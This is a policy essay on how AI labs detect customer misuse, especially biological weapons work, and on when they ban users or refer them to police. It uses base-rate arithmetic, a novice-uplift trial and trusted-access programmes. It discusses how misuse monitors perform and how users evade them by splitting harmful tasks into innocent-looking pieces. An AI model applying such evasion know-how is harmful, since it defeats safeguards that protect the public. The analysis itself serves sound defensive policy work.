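The four cases became public because of a massacre, an arrest, a leaked police report and a police raid. The public record doesn't include users whom a lab considered reporting but didn't, and who then hurt nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic could count them, but outsiders don't know whether there are dozens or many thousands.

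The gap matters most for Tumbler Ridge. Whether OpenAI was wrong in June 2025 not to refer the account to the police, given what its reviewers knew, depends on how many other accounts looked like it and what the police would have done with that many reports. The reviewers needed a rule they could apply to all of those accounts, and a rule loose enough to catch this one would have meant referring the others too. Most people will see the decision as an obvious mistake because they know about the shooting. OpenAI also knew about it when it said it would refer the account today, and ministers were pressing it to change, so its statement doesn't settle the question.

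The men in San Francisco and Namyangju said they were joking, but Anthropic may still have been right to report them, since a reviewer reading the messages could not have known whether they were. The Florida arrest does not show that the referral prevented a shooting, because the charge is about the words the woman allegedly typed, and the prosecution could succeed without proving that she meant to act on them.

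An independent decision-maker would face the same distortion. If an outsider blocked a referral and the user then killed someone, the public would blame the outsider, who would probably approve nearly every referral from then on. One way to test judgment without this problem is to hide the outcomes. OpenAI could mix the conversations it reviewed in June 2025 with those of other users it banned for violent content that month, and ask outside reviewers which users they would report, without telling them which user is which. The result would show whether outsiders would have reported this account, and how many harmless users they would also have reported.

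### Which lessons carry over to API customers

The lessons about timing apply best to API customers. In San Francisco and South Korea, days passed between a threat of violence and any contact with the user, and misuse in biology may develop over months, so a lab that wants to report the imagined biotech firm could usually wait a day for approval.

A sign-off requirement covers only the escalations a lab proposes. If a lab's reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag on the biotech firm's account, they would not request approval, and an outsider would have to examine a sample of dismissed cases to find the mistake. The second ChatGPT account also shows that a ban may not stop a dangerous customer, who can open another account under a new company name or go to a competitor.

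Business customers rarely threaten a lab's staff, but many compete with the lab, which creates a different conflict of interest. If an AI company and its customer both sell tools for planning biology experiments, the company's employees would be deciding whether to suspend a rival. Even if they were scrupulously fair, as Anthropic's staff may have been in August, the customer would have no way of knowing.

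Identifying a person is much harder when they use the model through the API. In the South Korean case, Anthropic's user information and an internet address were enough for the police to find the right home. For a user of the biotech firm's tool, the lab might have only the firm's details and a scrambled code for the user, so a referral would lead the police to the firm. The firm can match the code to a researcher and may know what they are working on. An outsider asked to approve the referral could therefore require the lab to contact the customer first, unless the customer is itself a suspect or might warn the user.

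Text from API customers is also harder to interpret than text from chat users. Someone who types a threat into a chat app is usually its author, even if it is a joke. An API customer might run a game, a tool for novelists or a service that checks social media posts for threats, which would constantly send the lab threatening messages written by other people. Requests about viruses are even harder to interpret, because a reviewer can recognise a threat to shoot someone without any training but needs training to recognise a gene therapy experiment.

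The legal point from Florida is also stranger here. An end user of the biotech firm's tool may not know which lab's model it uses, let alone whether the firm's contract with the lab allows human review. A contract the user has never seen might determine whether another person could view a threat the user typed.

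## What must a lab see to detect biological misuse?

In three of the four police cases, one or two messages were enough to alarm a reader. Someone using a model to work towards a biological weapon might never type anything alarming, because a vaccine researcher would ask many of the same questions. A lab may have to look at weeks of a customer's work to find this person.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of good work that looks dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Research like this is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used to help or harm people.

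An infectious agent could also kill many more people than a gunman, and few people would want a lab to wait for permission if waiting risked an epidemic. But real attempts are so rare that nearly all the scrutiny falls on honest scientists, who have the most to gain from requiring independent sign-off.

### How dangerous the labs think their models are

Labs try to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which they call uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's abilities and risks and defines two thresholds. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted customers can use it.

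A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

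Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so as a precaution it treats the model as if it has. The company applies the same label to less capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. API customers therefore don't need special access to use a model that Anthropic thinks might help a novice make a weapon.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 does not reach the CB-2 threshold because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. The company has been less sure about this threshold since June, when its system card for *Claude Fable 5* called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but doubts that Anthropic's tests would predict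 a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic brings in outside experts for some of its tests but decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, discusses the company's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is close to CB-1. A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach this threshold, and argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were enough.

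### Blocking one answer

The first layer of detection examines a single exchange. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as falling into a protected area of biology, the system has the less capable Opus 5 answer instead. This requires no human review and no record of the customer's earlier requests.

This layer is weak because it has little information to work with. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and reduced the number of biology requests that go to Opus 5 by about 85%. This mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable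 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

If the imagined biotech firm's tool ran on Fable, much of its traffic would therefore go to the weaker model, even if it was harmless. The firm could apply for Mythos through a programme for vetted life scientists, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded. Otherwise it would keep its access but get somewhat worse answers, and no one outside the firm would have seen its designs.

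Blocking also leaves some risk. Anthropic treats Opus 5, the fallback, as having reached CB-1, so that model needs its own protections. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists measures including classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, threat intelligence and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. With these in place, it considers the risk of a catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

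### Linking many requests

The second layer of detection looks for patterns over time. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, with human review when needed. OpenAI can suspend accounts for misuse. For biology, it says it may also investigate the user further and, "in egregious cases", notify the police. This gives more detail about referral than its API rules do, but OpenAI doesn't define "egregious".

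A lab can't detect much biological misuse without stored data. One question about growing a virus reveals almost nothing about why the person asked it. A month of questions might show a recognisable project, with a target disease, a dosing problem and a regulator's deadline, or it might show one end user whose questions have nothing to do with their employer's work. Under zero data retention, a lab can judge only one exchange at a time. Anthropic's 30-day default makes longer patterns visible, though a patient misuser could easily take longer than that.

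Software can do most of the linking. A person is useful when the pattern is ambiguous, but needs to know some biology. OpenAI ran into this problem when it hired red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most lacked expertise in biological risk and might not have been able to tell whether an answer was harmful, while most biologists had no experience of attacking models. OpenAI paired the two groups for its most sophisticated tests.

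Reviewers of customer traffic presumably need the same mix of skills. An untrained reviewer might ban a gene therapy firm for mentioning viruses, or fail to recognize a dangerous plan. Anyone asked to approve an escalation would need those skills too. A retired judge could decide whether a lab had followed its rules but would need a biologist's help to judge whether the evidence was meaningful.

### A trial with 153 novices

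The most direct public evidence on how a model affects a novice's laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other half had only the internet.

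The participants worked towards five goals that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: learning to handle small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Gene therapy companies use the same type of harmless virus, so the substitute for dangerous work was similar to the imagined firm's everyday work.

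Having a model made no significant difference to the main result. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often got DNA sequences wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers could test this.

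The trial does not rule out a real effect. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Since hardly anyone did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

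Applying this result to the models of late 2026 would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and the models they tested are more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using models. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with trained scientists.

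Newer test scores don't settle the question either. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But the models in the trial had also beaten experts on written tests, and their users still struggled in the lab. The trial gives good reason to distrust claims, based only on test scores, that a model can help someone make a weapon, but no reason to assume that the gap between test scores and lab results will last.

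Participants in the trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or around 850 each in total, and nearly all of them still failed to finish. At that pace, a novice would send about 23 more prompts during a day spent waiting for an outsider's approval. The delay would matter more with a model that works through many steps on its own after a single request. Mythos 5.1 already passes the mark that Anthropic considers notable on two long tests of such work.

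### The argument for rapid bans

Every classifier misses some requests, and people keep finding new jailbreaks. One response is that a lab can tolerate this if it finds misusers and bans them quickly. The argument depends on dangerous help taking many requests, so that the lab can stop a misuser by noticing just one of them.

As an invented example, suppose a misuser needs 200 useful answers and monitoring has a 2% chance of catching each request. The chance of getting through all 200 unnoticed is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so monitoring would catch about 98% of such misusers even though it misses most of their requests. A ban, possibly followed by a call to the police, would then stop the person from learning by trial and error.

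Detection depends mainly on how many requests the misuser needs to make. If ten answers were enough, the same monitor would miss the misuser about 82% of the time. Anthropic assumes in its testing that the harmful processes are long, since it studies help with multi-step tasks that have many bottlenecks rather than single answers. The novices' experience also suggests that the processes are long. But a model close to CB-2 might give much more help in each answer, and the argument that a misuser needs many requests gets weaker as models improve.

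The calculation also assumes that each request gives the lab an independent chance to detect misuse. If the monitor misses the first request for a reason that applies to all the others, the true odds are much worse than 2%. The lab must also know that the 200 requests came from one person. When they come through an API customer, that depends on the customer sending codes that distinguish its end users.

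Customers' main objection is privacy. To get even a 2% chance of detection per request, the lab has to scan all of its customers' biology traffic, store weeks of it and have people read whatever looks worst. Even if they read only one request in a thousand, the reading would not be spread evenly. A bookshop's chatbot might never come up, while the biotech firm, whose normal work resembles misuse, might come up every week. The lab's reviewers would need context to judge the firm's requests, so they would end up reading about its unpublished designs as well.

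Supporters of rapid bans could reply that biotech firms lose something with or without monitoring. A lab that can't look for patterns across requests has to rely on blocking individual answers, and Fable's launch showed how blunt that can be. Some biotech firms would let the lab read their requests in exchange for a better model, while others would rather use the weaker model and keep their secrets. The argument for rapid bans doesn't show that the lab should make this choice for them, but it does show that a sign-off requirement that delayed every ban by a week would undo much of the benefit of monitoring.

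### Which steps have to be fast

A lab has to block an answer within seconds, because it can't take back information once the user has it. Software already does this without exposing anything to a human reader, so there is little reason to require approval. The lab should preserve the flagged data just as quickly, without opening it, so that nothing is lost while someone decides whether the lab may read it.

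The lab also needs to be able to pause access within minutes or hours. If monitoring suggests that a misuser is getting useful answers, each hour of delay could matter, particularly with a model that works on its own. The pause could cover only biology requests, or only one end user if the customer sends codes that identify its users. Even a narrow pause would hurt an innocent firm, so it should expire after a day or two unless someone approves an extension.

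Once the lab has paused a firm's access, human review of the flagged exchange can usually wait a few hours, and a search of the firm's wider history can wait a day. These steps reveal the firm's secrets, and delaying them adds little risk because the firm is no longer getting help. The firm would want the review to happen soon, since a trained reader might clear the firm. A permanent ban can wait several days, which gives the firm time to explain what it was doing.

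Deciding when to warn other labs is harder. A misuser who notices the pause may go straight to a competitor, so a warning that arrives a week later may be useless, but a mistaken one could lead all of the firm's suppliers to cut it off. The lab should probably warn the others as soon as a trained reviewer confirms the suspicion, but not before.

Most referrals can wait a day or more for approval, because biological work is slow and a vague report about a gene therapy firm would waste police time. But if a lab sees evidence that someone already has a dangerous agent or is about to use one, it should call the authorities at once and seek approval afterwards, even though it can't undo the call.

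## How often would a flag be wrong, and what does each mistake cost?

Most customers a lab flags for suspected weapons work will be innocent, even if its software is very accurate, because so few customers are trying to make weapons. How reliable a flag is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of customers who are doing what the lab is looking for.

Labs don't publish base rates for serious misuse, and for biological weapons they probably don't know them. Even milder violations have low rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.95% of the model's answers in realistic conversations would comply with the company's harassment policy. That leaves about one violation in 2,000 answers, and weapons work must be much rarer than harassment.

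### Ten misusers among a million customers

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 10 are misusers. Its classifier flags 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 misusers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Precision, the share of flagged customers who are misusers, is 9 out of about 1,009, or about 0.9%.

Lab staff then read the flagged traffic. They keep 90% of the misusers and 2% of the innocent customers under suspicion. On average, that leaves 8.1 misusers and 20 innocent customers, so precision rises to about 29%. If the lab banned everyone its reviewers still suspected, more than two thirds of the bans would be mistakes.

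Now suppose the lab needs approval from an independent decision-maker, who approves 95% of the real cases and 20% of the false ones. That leaves about 7.7 misusers and 4 innocent customers, so precision is about 66%. The decision-maker would also wrongly clear 0.4 misusers on average, or about two for every five times the lab went through the whole process.

The 20% figure assumes that the outsider notices things the lab's reviewers did not. An outsider who sees only the file those reviewers prepared may make the same mistakes. If the outsider still approves 95% of the real cases but also approves 80% of the false ones, 16 innocent customers still face escalation and precision is only about 32%. The lab would have accepted a delay and missed the same 0.4 misusers to improve precision by about three percentage points.

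| Stage | Misusers remaining | Innocent customers remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |
| After a gate that makes its own judgment | 7.7 | 4 | 66% |
| After a gate that mostly repeats the reviewers' errors | 7.7 | 16 | 32% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a customer is a misuser by the share of real cases it keeps divided by the share of false cases it keeps. The classifier multiplies the odds by 900, the reviewers by 45 and the independent gate by 4.75. The gate that repeats the reviewers' errors multiplies them by about 1.2, where a factor of 1 would mean it added no information. A gate is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the reviewers'.

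The result also depends on the base rate of misuse. With 100 misusers instead of 10, human review alone would reach a precision of about 80%, and the independent gate would raise it to 95%, so an outsider has much less to correct when misuse is common.

### Why a second check may repeat the first one's mistakes

Face recognition is a good place to study shared errors, because researchers can know for certain which matches are wrong. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained reviewers on pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms could wrongly match. The reviewers wrongly accepted fewer than 10% of the pairs that an algorithm would match only on a lenient setting, but more than 20% of those it would match on a strict one. A strict setting removes the easy mistakes, leaving pairs of people who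 really do look alike.

Similarly, in the invented example, the 20 innocent customers still under suspicion after human review are probably those whose traffic looks most like weapons work. An outsider would find them harder to clear than the original thousand, so clearing 80% of them is an ambitious target.

The reviewers in the study also rejected a third of the genuine matches. That may be partly because three quarters of the pairs showed different people, but a sceptical outsider can also clear guilty customers. The reviewers had not been told what the algorithm decided, whereas an outsider at a lab might know what its staff had concluded. Edakoth and colleagues warn that reviewers who know the verdict may catch fewer errors, so a lab could show the outsider the traffic before its own staff's conclusions.

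A lab might prefer to use a second AI model as the gate because it would answer in seconds and no other person would see the customer's data, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A lab that used its newest model to check its own classifier's decisions might therefore end up with a gate close to the one that multiplies the odds by 1.2.

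Two checks do better together when they work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) compared classifiers that read a conversation's text with probes, which are small programs that read the model's internal activity as it answers. The errors of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

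For the imagined biotech firm, different evidence might come from calling its chief scientist or checking its registered gene therapy trial. An outsider who only rereads the flagged questions would be judging the same ambiguous text as everyone before them, no matter how independent of the lab they are.

### How accurate are real monitors?

The invented classifier wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand, which would be a good result in computer security. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins, because nearly all the activity it monitors is harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions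 near 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the invented lab would flag 10,000 innocent customers to find its 9 misusers.

Some AI classifiers look much better than that. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that their system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The system's first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which cleared nearly all of it. Some of the refused requests may have been real misuse, so the false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%.

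But the figure is a share of requests, so a firm that made 10,000 requests a month would expect about five flags. If flags fell at random, it would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. A lab that escalated after a single flag would read the traffic of nearly every busy customer.

False flags are also more common in some kinds of work than others. The probe in the Claude study flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in cybersecurity. Their probe, developed at the AI company Reflection AI, caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions when they set it to flag about 5% of harmless sessions. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity.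 A stricter setting reduced the rate for harmless cybersecurity requests to 2%, but the share of harmful requests it caught in that test fell from 79% to 68%.

In biology, the burden on honest users varies greatly between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. A refusal isn't a finding that a sequence is dangerous, but a company that treated refusals as warning signs would suspect honest biologists more than five times as often with Sonnet 5 as with Opus 4.8.

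The average false alarm rate can understate the biotech firm's risk of being wrongly flagged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all 1,000 false flags fall on the lab's 5,000 honest virology customers. Their false alarm rate would be 20% instead of the 0.1% average. Once a reviewer knows that a customer works in virology, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by only 4.5. Because the flag mostly confirms that the customer works in virology, the reviewer needs some other reason for suspicion.

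### Setting a budget for false alarms

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent carries out tasks for a user. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, as a patient misuser of the biotech firm's tool might. When allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the split-up tasks.

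The monitors were much worse at timing. Only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations were first flagged between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Someone who opened the file at that point might find little in it to justify a ban, even if the flag had caught a real misuser.

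Most of the monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the model refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, and they warn that monitors would interrupt or escalate many such users. A lab deciding on a ban might reasonably disagree, since a user who was refused help with a weapon still asked for it. But if an innocent firm asked a badly worded question, the refusal has already dealt with any danger.

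An AI model generated the conversations, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the monitors would work against someone deliberately evading them, so real results could be worse. Even if the results held in practice, a 10% limit would mean flagging 100,000 innocent customers in the invented example.

Precision depends on a base rate that the lab doesn't know, which makes it a difficult target to use when deciding how many false alarms to accept. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of monitors, assumes that 8% of cases are malicious when it calculates precision. At that rate, nearly 99% of the invented classifier's flags would be correct, but at ten misusers per million customers, only 0.9% would be.

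Pramod and colleagues argue that review capacity should set the limit on false flags. The lab works out what share of harmless traffic its staff can check, sets each candidate monitor to flag no more than that share, and chooses the one that catches the most misuse. It can set these thresholds using only harmless traffic, which it has in abundance, without guessing the base rate of misuse.

This is a sensible way to decide how many cases people should read, but it can't justify doing anything else to the customers. A flag within the budget may still have a 99% chance of being wrong. The budget also depends on how many reviewers the lab chooses to hire, so a lab could look for less misuse just by hiring fewer. A limit on the average lets all the false alarms fall on virologists, so the lab should set a separate limit for them, even though it would then miss more of any misusers in that group.

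### What does a mistake cost?

A wrongful ban on the biotech firm also cuts off its clients, though a warning period like OpenAI's seven days would give the firm some time to find another supplier. Wrongful bans are numerous, since Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

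A mistaken human review costs much less money but happens far more often. In the invented example, the lab's staff read the private work of about 1,000 innocent customers to find 9 misusers. Few of those customers would know, so the lab would get hardly any complaints and might conclude that the reading did no harm.

A referral can bring police to the home of someone who turns out to be harmless, as in Namyangju. For a scientist, even an investigation that ends without charges could frighten off employers, investors and research partners.

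Other customers would hear about cases like these and change what they ask. A vaccine researcher might avoid questions about how a virus spreads, or move to a model that nobody monitors. This slows the research, and the lab loses the chance to learn that the customer is harmless. The harm is hard to measure because it falls partly on people the lab never flagged.

If a lab fails to flag a customer who is misusing its model, the harm can range from a stolen customer database to an epidemic. The victims are usually outsiders with no say in the lab's thresholds for flagging.

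An attack by someone the lab had failed to ban could bring lawsuits and new regulation, whereas losing one small biotech customer would barely affect its revenue. A lab deciding alone will therefore tend to act too quickly against small customers and perhaps too slowly against its largest ones. An outside decision-maker could give full weight to the customer's losses.

### How likely should misuse be before a lab acts?

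Let p be the probability that a customer is a misuser, given all the evidence so far. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent customer, and let L be the loss from failing to act against a real misuser. If the lab acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it doesn't act, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If missing real misuse is as bad as wrongly acting against a customer, the lab should act when misuse is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the lab should act when the probability of misuse is above 10%.

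Suppose that a miss does 1,000 units of harm and that a person reading an innocent customer's traffic does 1. The threshold for human review is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, and a classifier flag with 0.9% precision is well above it. But the biotech firm's unpublished designs might raise the harm of a mistaken review to 20 units, which would raise the threshold to about 2%. One flag would then not be enough, and the lab should first look for a second signal or ask the firm about its work.

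If a wrongful ban costs 500, the threshold for a ban is 33%. The reviewers' 29% and the 32% from the gate that mostly repeats their errors both fall short, while the gate that makes its own judgment clears the threshold at 66%. This conclusion depends on the costs. A lab that put a wrongful ban at 200 would have a threshold of 17% and could rely on its reviewers alone.

If a wrongful referral costs 3,000, the lab needs to be 75% sure before it calls the police, so even the 66% is too low without more evidence, such as the customer's failure to explain the work. But if the customer might already have a dangerous agent, not calling the police could cost 30,000, and the threshold would fall to about 9%, which is the argument for an emergency exception.

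L should include only the harm that the step would prevent. A ban prevents little if the misuser can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon, and a referral after a ban prevents only the harm the person could still do elsewhere. The consequences of a mistake change at every step, so one standard of evidence for all of them will be too strict for some steps or too loose for others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has this problem because it allows anything from a warning to termination on suspicion.

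Compared with banning everyone the reviewers still suspect, the independent gate spares 16 innocent customers and misses 0.4 misusers. Ignoring the harm from delay, it is worthwhile if missing a misuser is less than about 40 times as bad as banning an innocent customer. The gate that repeats the reviewers' errors spares only 4 innocent customers, so its threshold is about 10 times. If misuse were ten times as common, the independent gate would still spare 16 innocent customers but would miss 4 misusers, and its threshold would fall to about 4 times.

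### What if a miss could be catastrophic?

A biological attack could easily be worse than 40 wrongful bans, or 40,000. The threshold C / (C + L) approaches zero as L grows, so it seems that a lab should ban a customer on almost any suspicion of weapons work. OpenAI has a similar reason for refusing to wait for an attack before deciding on its safeguards, but its argument is about how strong the safeguards should be for everyone. It doesn't settle how much evidence the company needs against one customer.

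Taken literally, this reasoning justifies too many bans when a miss is very costly. If a miss costs 10 million units instead of 1,000, the threshold for a ban falls to about 1 in 20,000, and the lab should ban all 1,009 flagged customers. If a miss costs 1 billion, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2 million. The classifier missed one misuser among the roughly 999,000 customers it did not flag, so each of them has about a 1 in a million chance of being that person. That is above the threshold, so the lab should ban all of its customers, flagged or not.

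Someone who takes the danger seriously could accept something close to this and say that labs shouldn't offer such models for biology at all. Anthropic came fairly close to that when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Compared with closing a thousand people's accounts on a 0.9% suspicion, blocking dangerous answers for everyone does less harm and spreads it across all users, and no individual has to defend themselves against an accusation. An enormous L is therefore a better argument for restricting the model than for punishing customers on weak evidence.

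A lab can also block the most dangerous answers while it investigates, rather than banning the customer immediately or doing nothing. According to *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI consulted experts and found that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with AI. Waiting another day therefore risks the harm that the customer could do with one more day of restricted access, which is far smaller than the harm of an epidemic. This argument, like the one for rapid bans, gets weaker as models give more help in each answer.

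*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar middle course in computer security, using waiting-time policies to respond to alarms. Acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A lab could likewise start with a mild response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If such refusals cost an innocent firm 5 units, their threshold is 0.5% even with L at 1,000, so a single classifier flag is enough to justify them.

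Acting on every suspicion would also raise C. Police who received 1,009 reports about virologists, 9 of them real, would soon stop taking such reports seriously and might not read the next real one. Bans could drive biologists away and delay a vaccine in an epidemic, so both banning and not banning carry a very small chance of an enormous loss. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to say which is larger.

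Even so, the size of L matters for the design of a gate. If the outsider's refusal restored full access, the 0.4 misusers whom the gate wrongly cleared could immediately resume their misuse. For biological weapons, restoring full access to 16 innocent customers would not justify that risk. When the outsider rejects a ban in a biology case, the lab should be able to keep the more cautious model in place for a limited time and request the ban again if new evidence appears. The 16 innocent customers would get worse answers for a few weeks but keep their accounts.

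## Can identity checks replace later scrutiny?

A flag is weak evidence partly because the lab knows little about the customer. In the invented example, only 0.9% of flagged customers were misusers, and the lab had no reason to suspect one customer more than another before the flag. If it knew which customers were established gene therapy companies, it could interpret the same flag differently. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could provide that information without exposing unpublished designs, and a lab that trusted them might need to read less traffic later.

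### From bank accounts to API accounts

Banks have long experience with identity checks. A bank first identifies the customer, usually from a name, address, date of birth and official document. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the people who ultimately own or control it, because a criminal can hide behind a company registered in someone else's name. US banks generally look for anyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person who runs the business. The bank then judges the risk from the type of business, the countries involved and the planned use of the account, and updates that assessment as the customer changes.

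Banks keep monitoring customers who pass identity checks. They watch transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, and KYC helps them tell which are suspicious. For example, a large cash deposit every Monday is normal for a nightclub but odd for a software consultant.

An AI lab can copy most of this. It can check a company's registration, ask what the company wants the model for, and notice if a gene therapy firm changes owners or starts asking about something else. Finding out who is really using the account is difficult because that includes end users as well as owners. The closest banking parallel is a bank that moves money for another bank's customers and has to rely on the other bank's checks.

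### What labs require now

OpenAI may require verification before it gives a customer access to certain models or features. According to *API Organization Verification*, it asks a business for its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar requirements. Neither company lists a firm's owners among the information it requests, so a misuser with a newly registered company and a cooperative front man might pass.

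Identity checks establish that a customer exists. Customers who want a less restricted model have to join a trusted access programme, which also looks at their work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but verified security staff face fewer blocks.

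| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Use in products for outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Separate approval; no products that let customers prompt the model |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Separate approval, for services run by the organisation's own staff |
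| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Separate approval, for services run by the organisation's own staff |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some models, but usually not the newest | No |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models | No |
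| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology research | Only the activities in the approved application |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | An older life sciences model, with stricter monitoring | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations, after further review | The newest life sciences model | No |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence at each tier. An organisation applying for Defense Access verifies its business, describes its security work and confirms that it has basic protections, such as replacing its API keys at least every seven days. A firm that tests clients' defences and wants Red Team Access also needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has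 done recent work for clients. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so outsiders already take part in this decision about a customer.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. Customers must report suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Request access* also requires applicants for GPT-Rosalind to have a named person accountable for safety.

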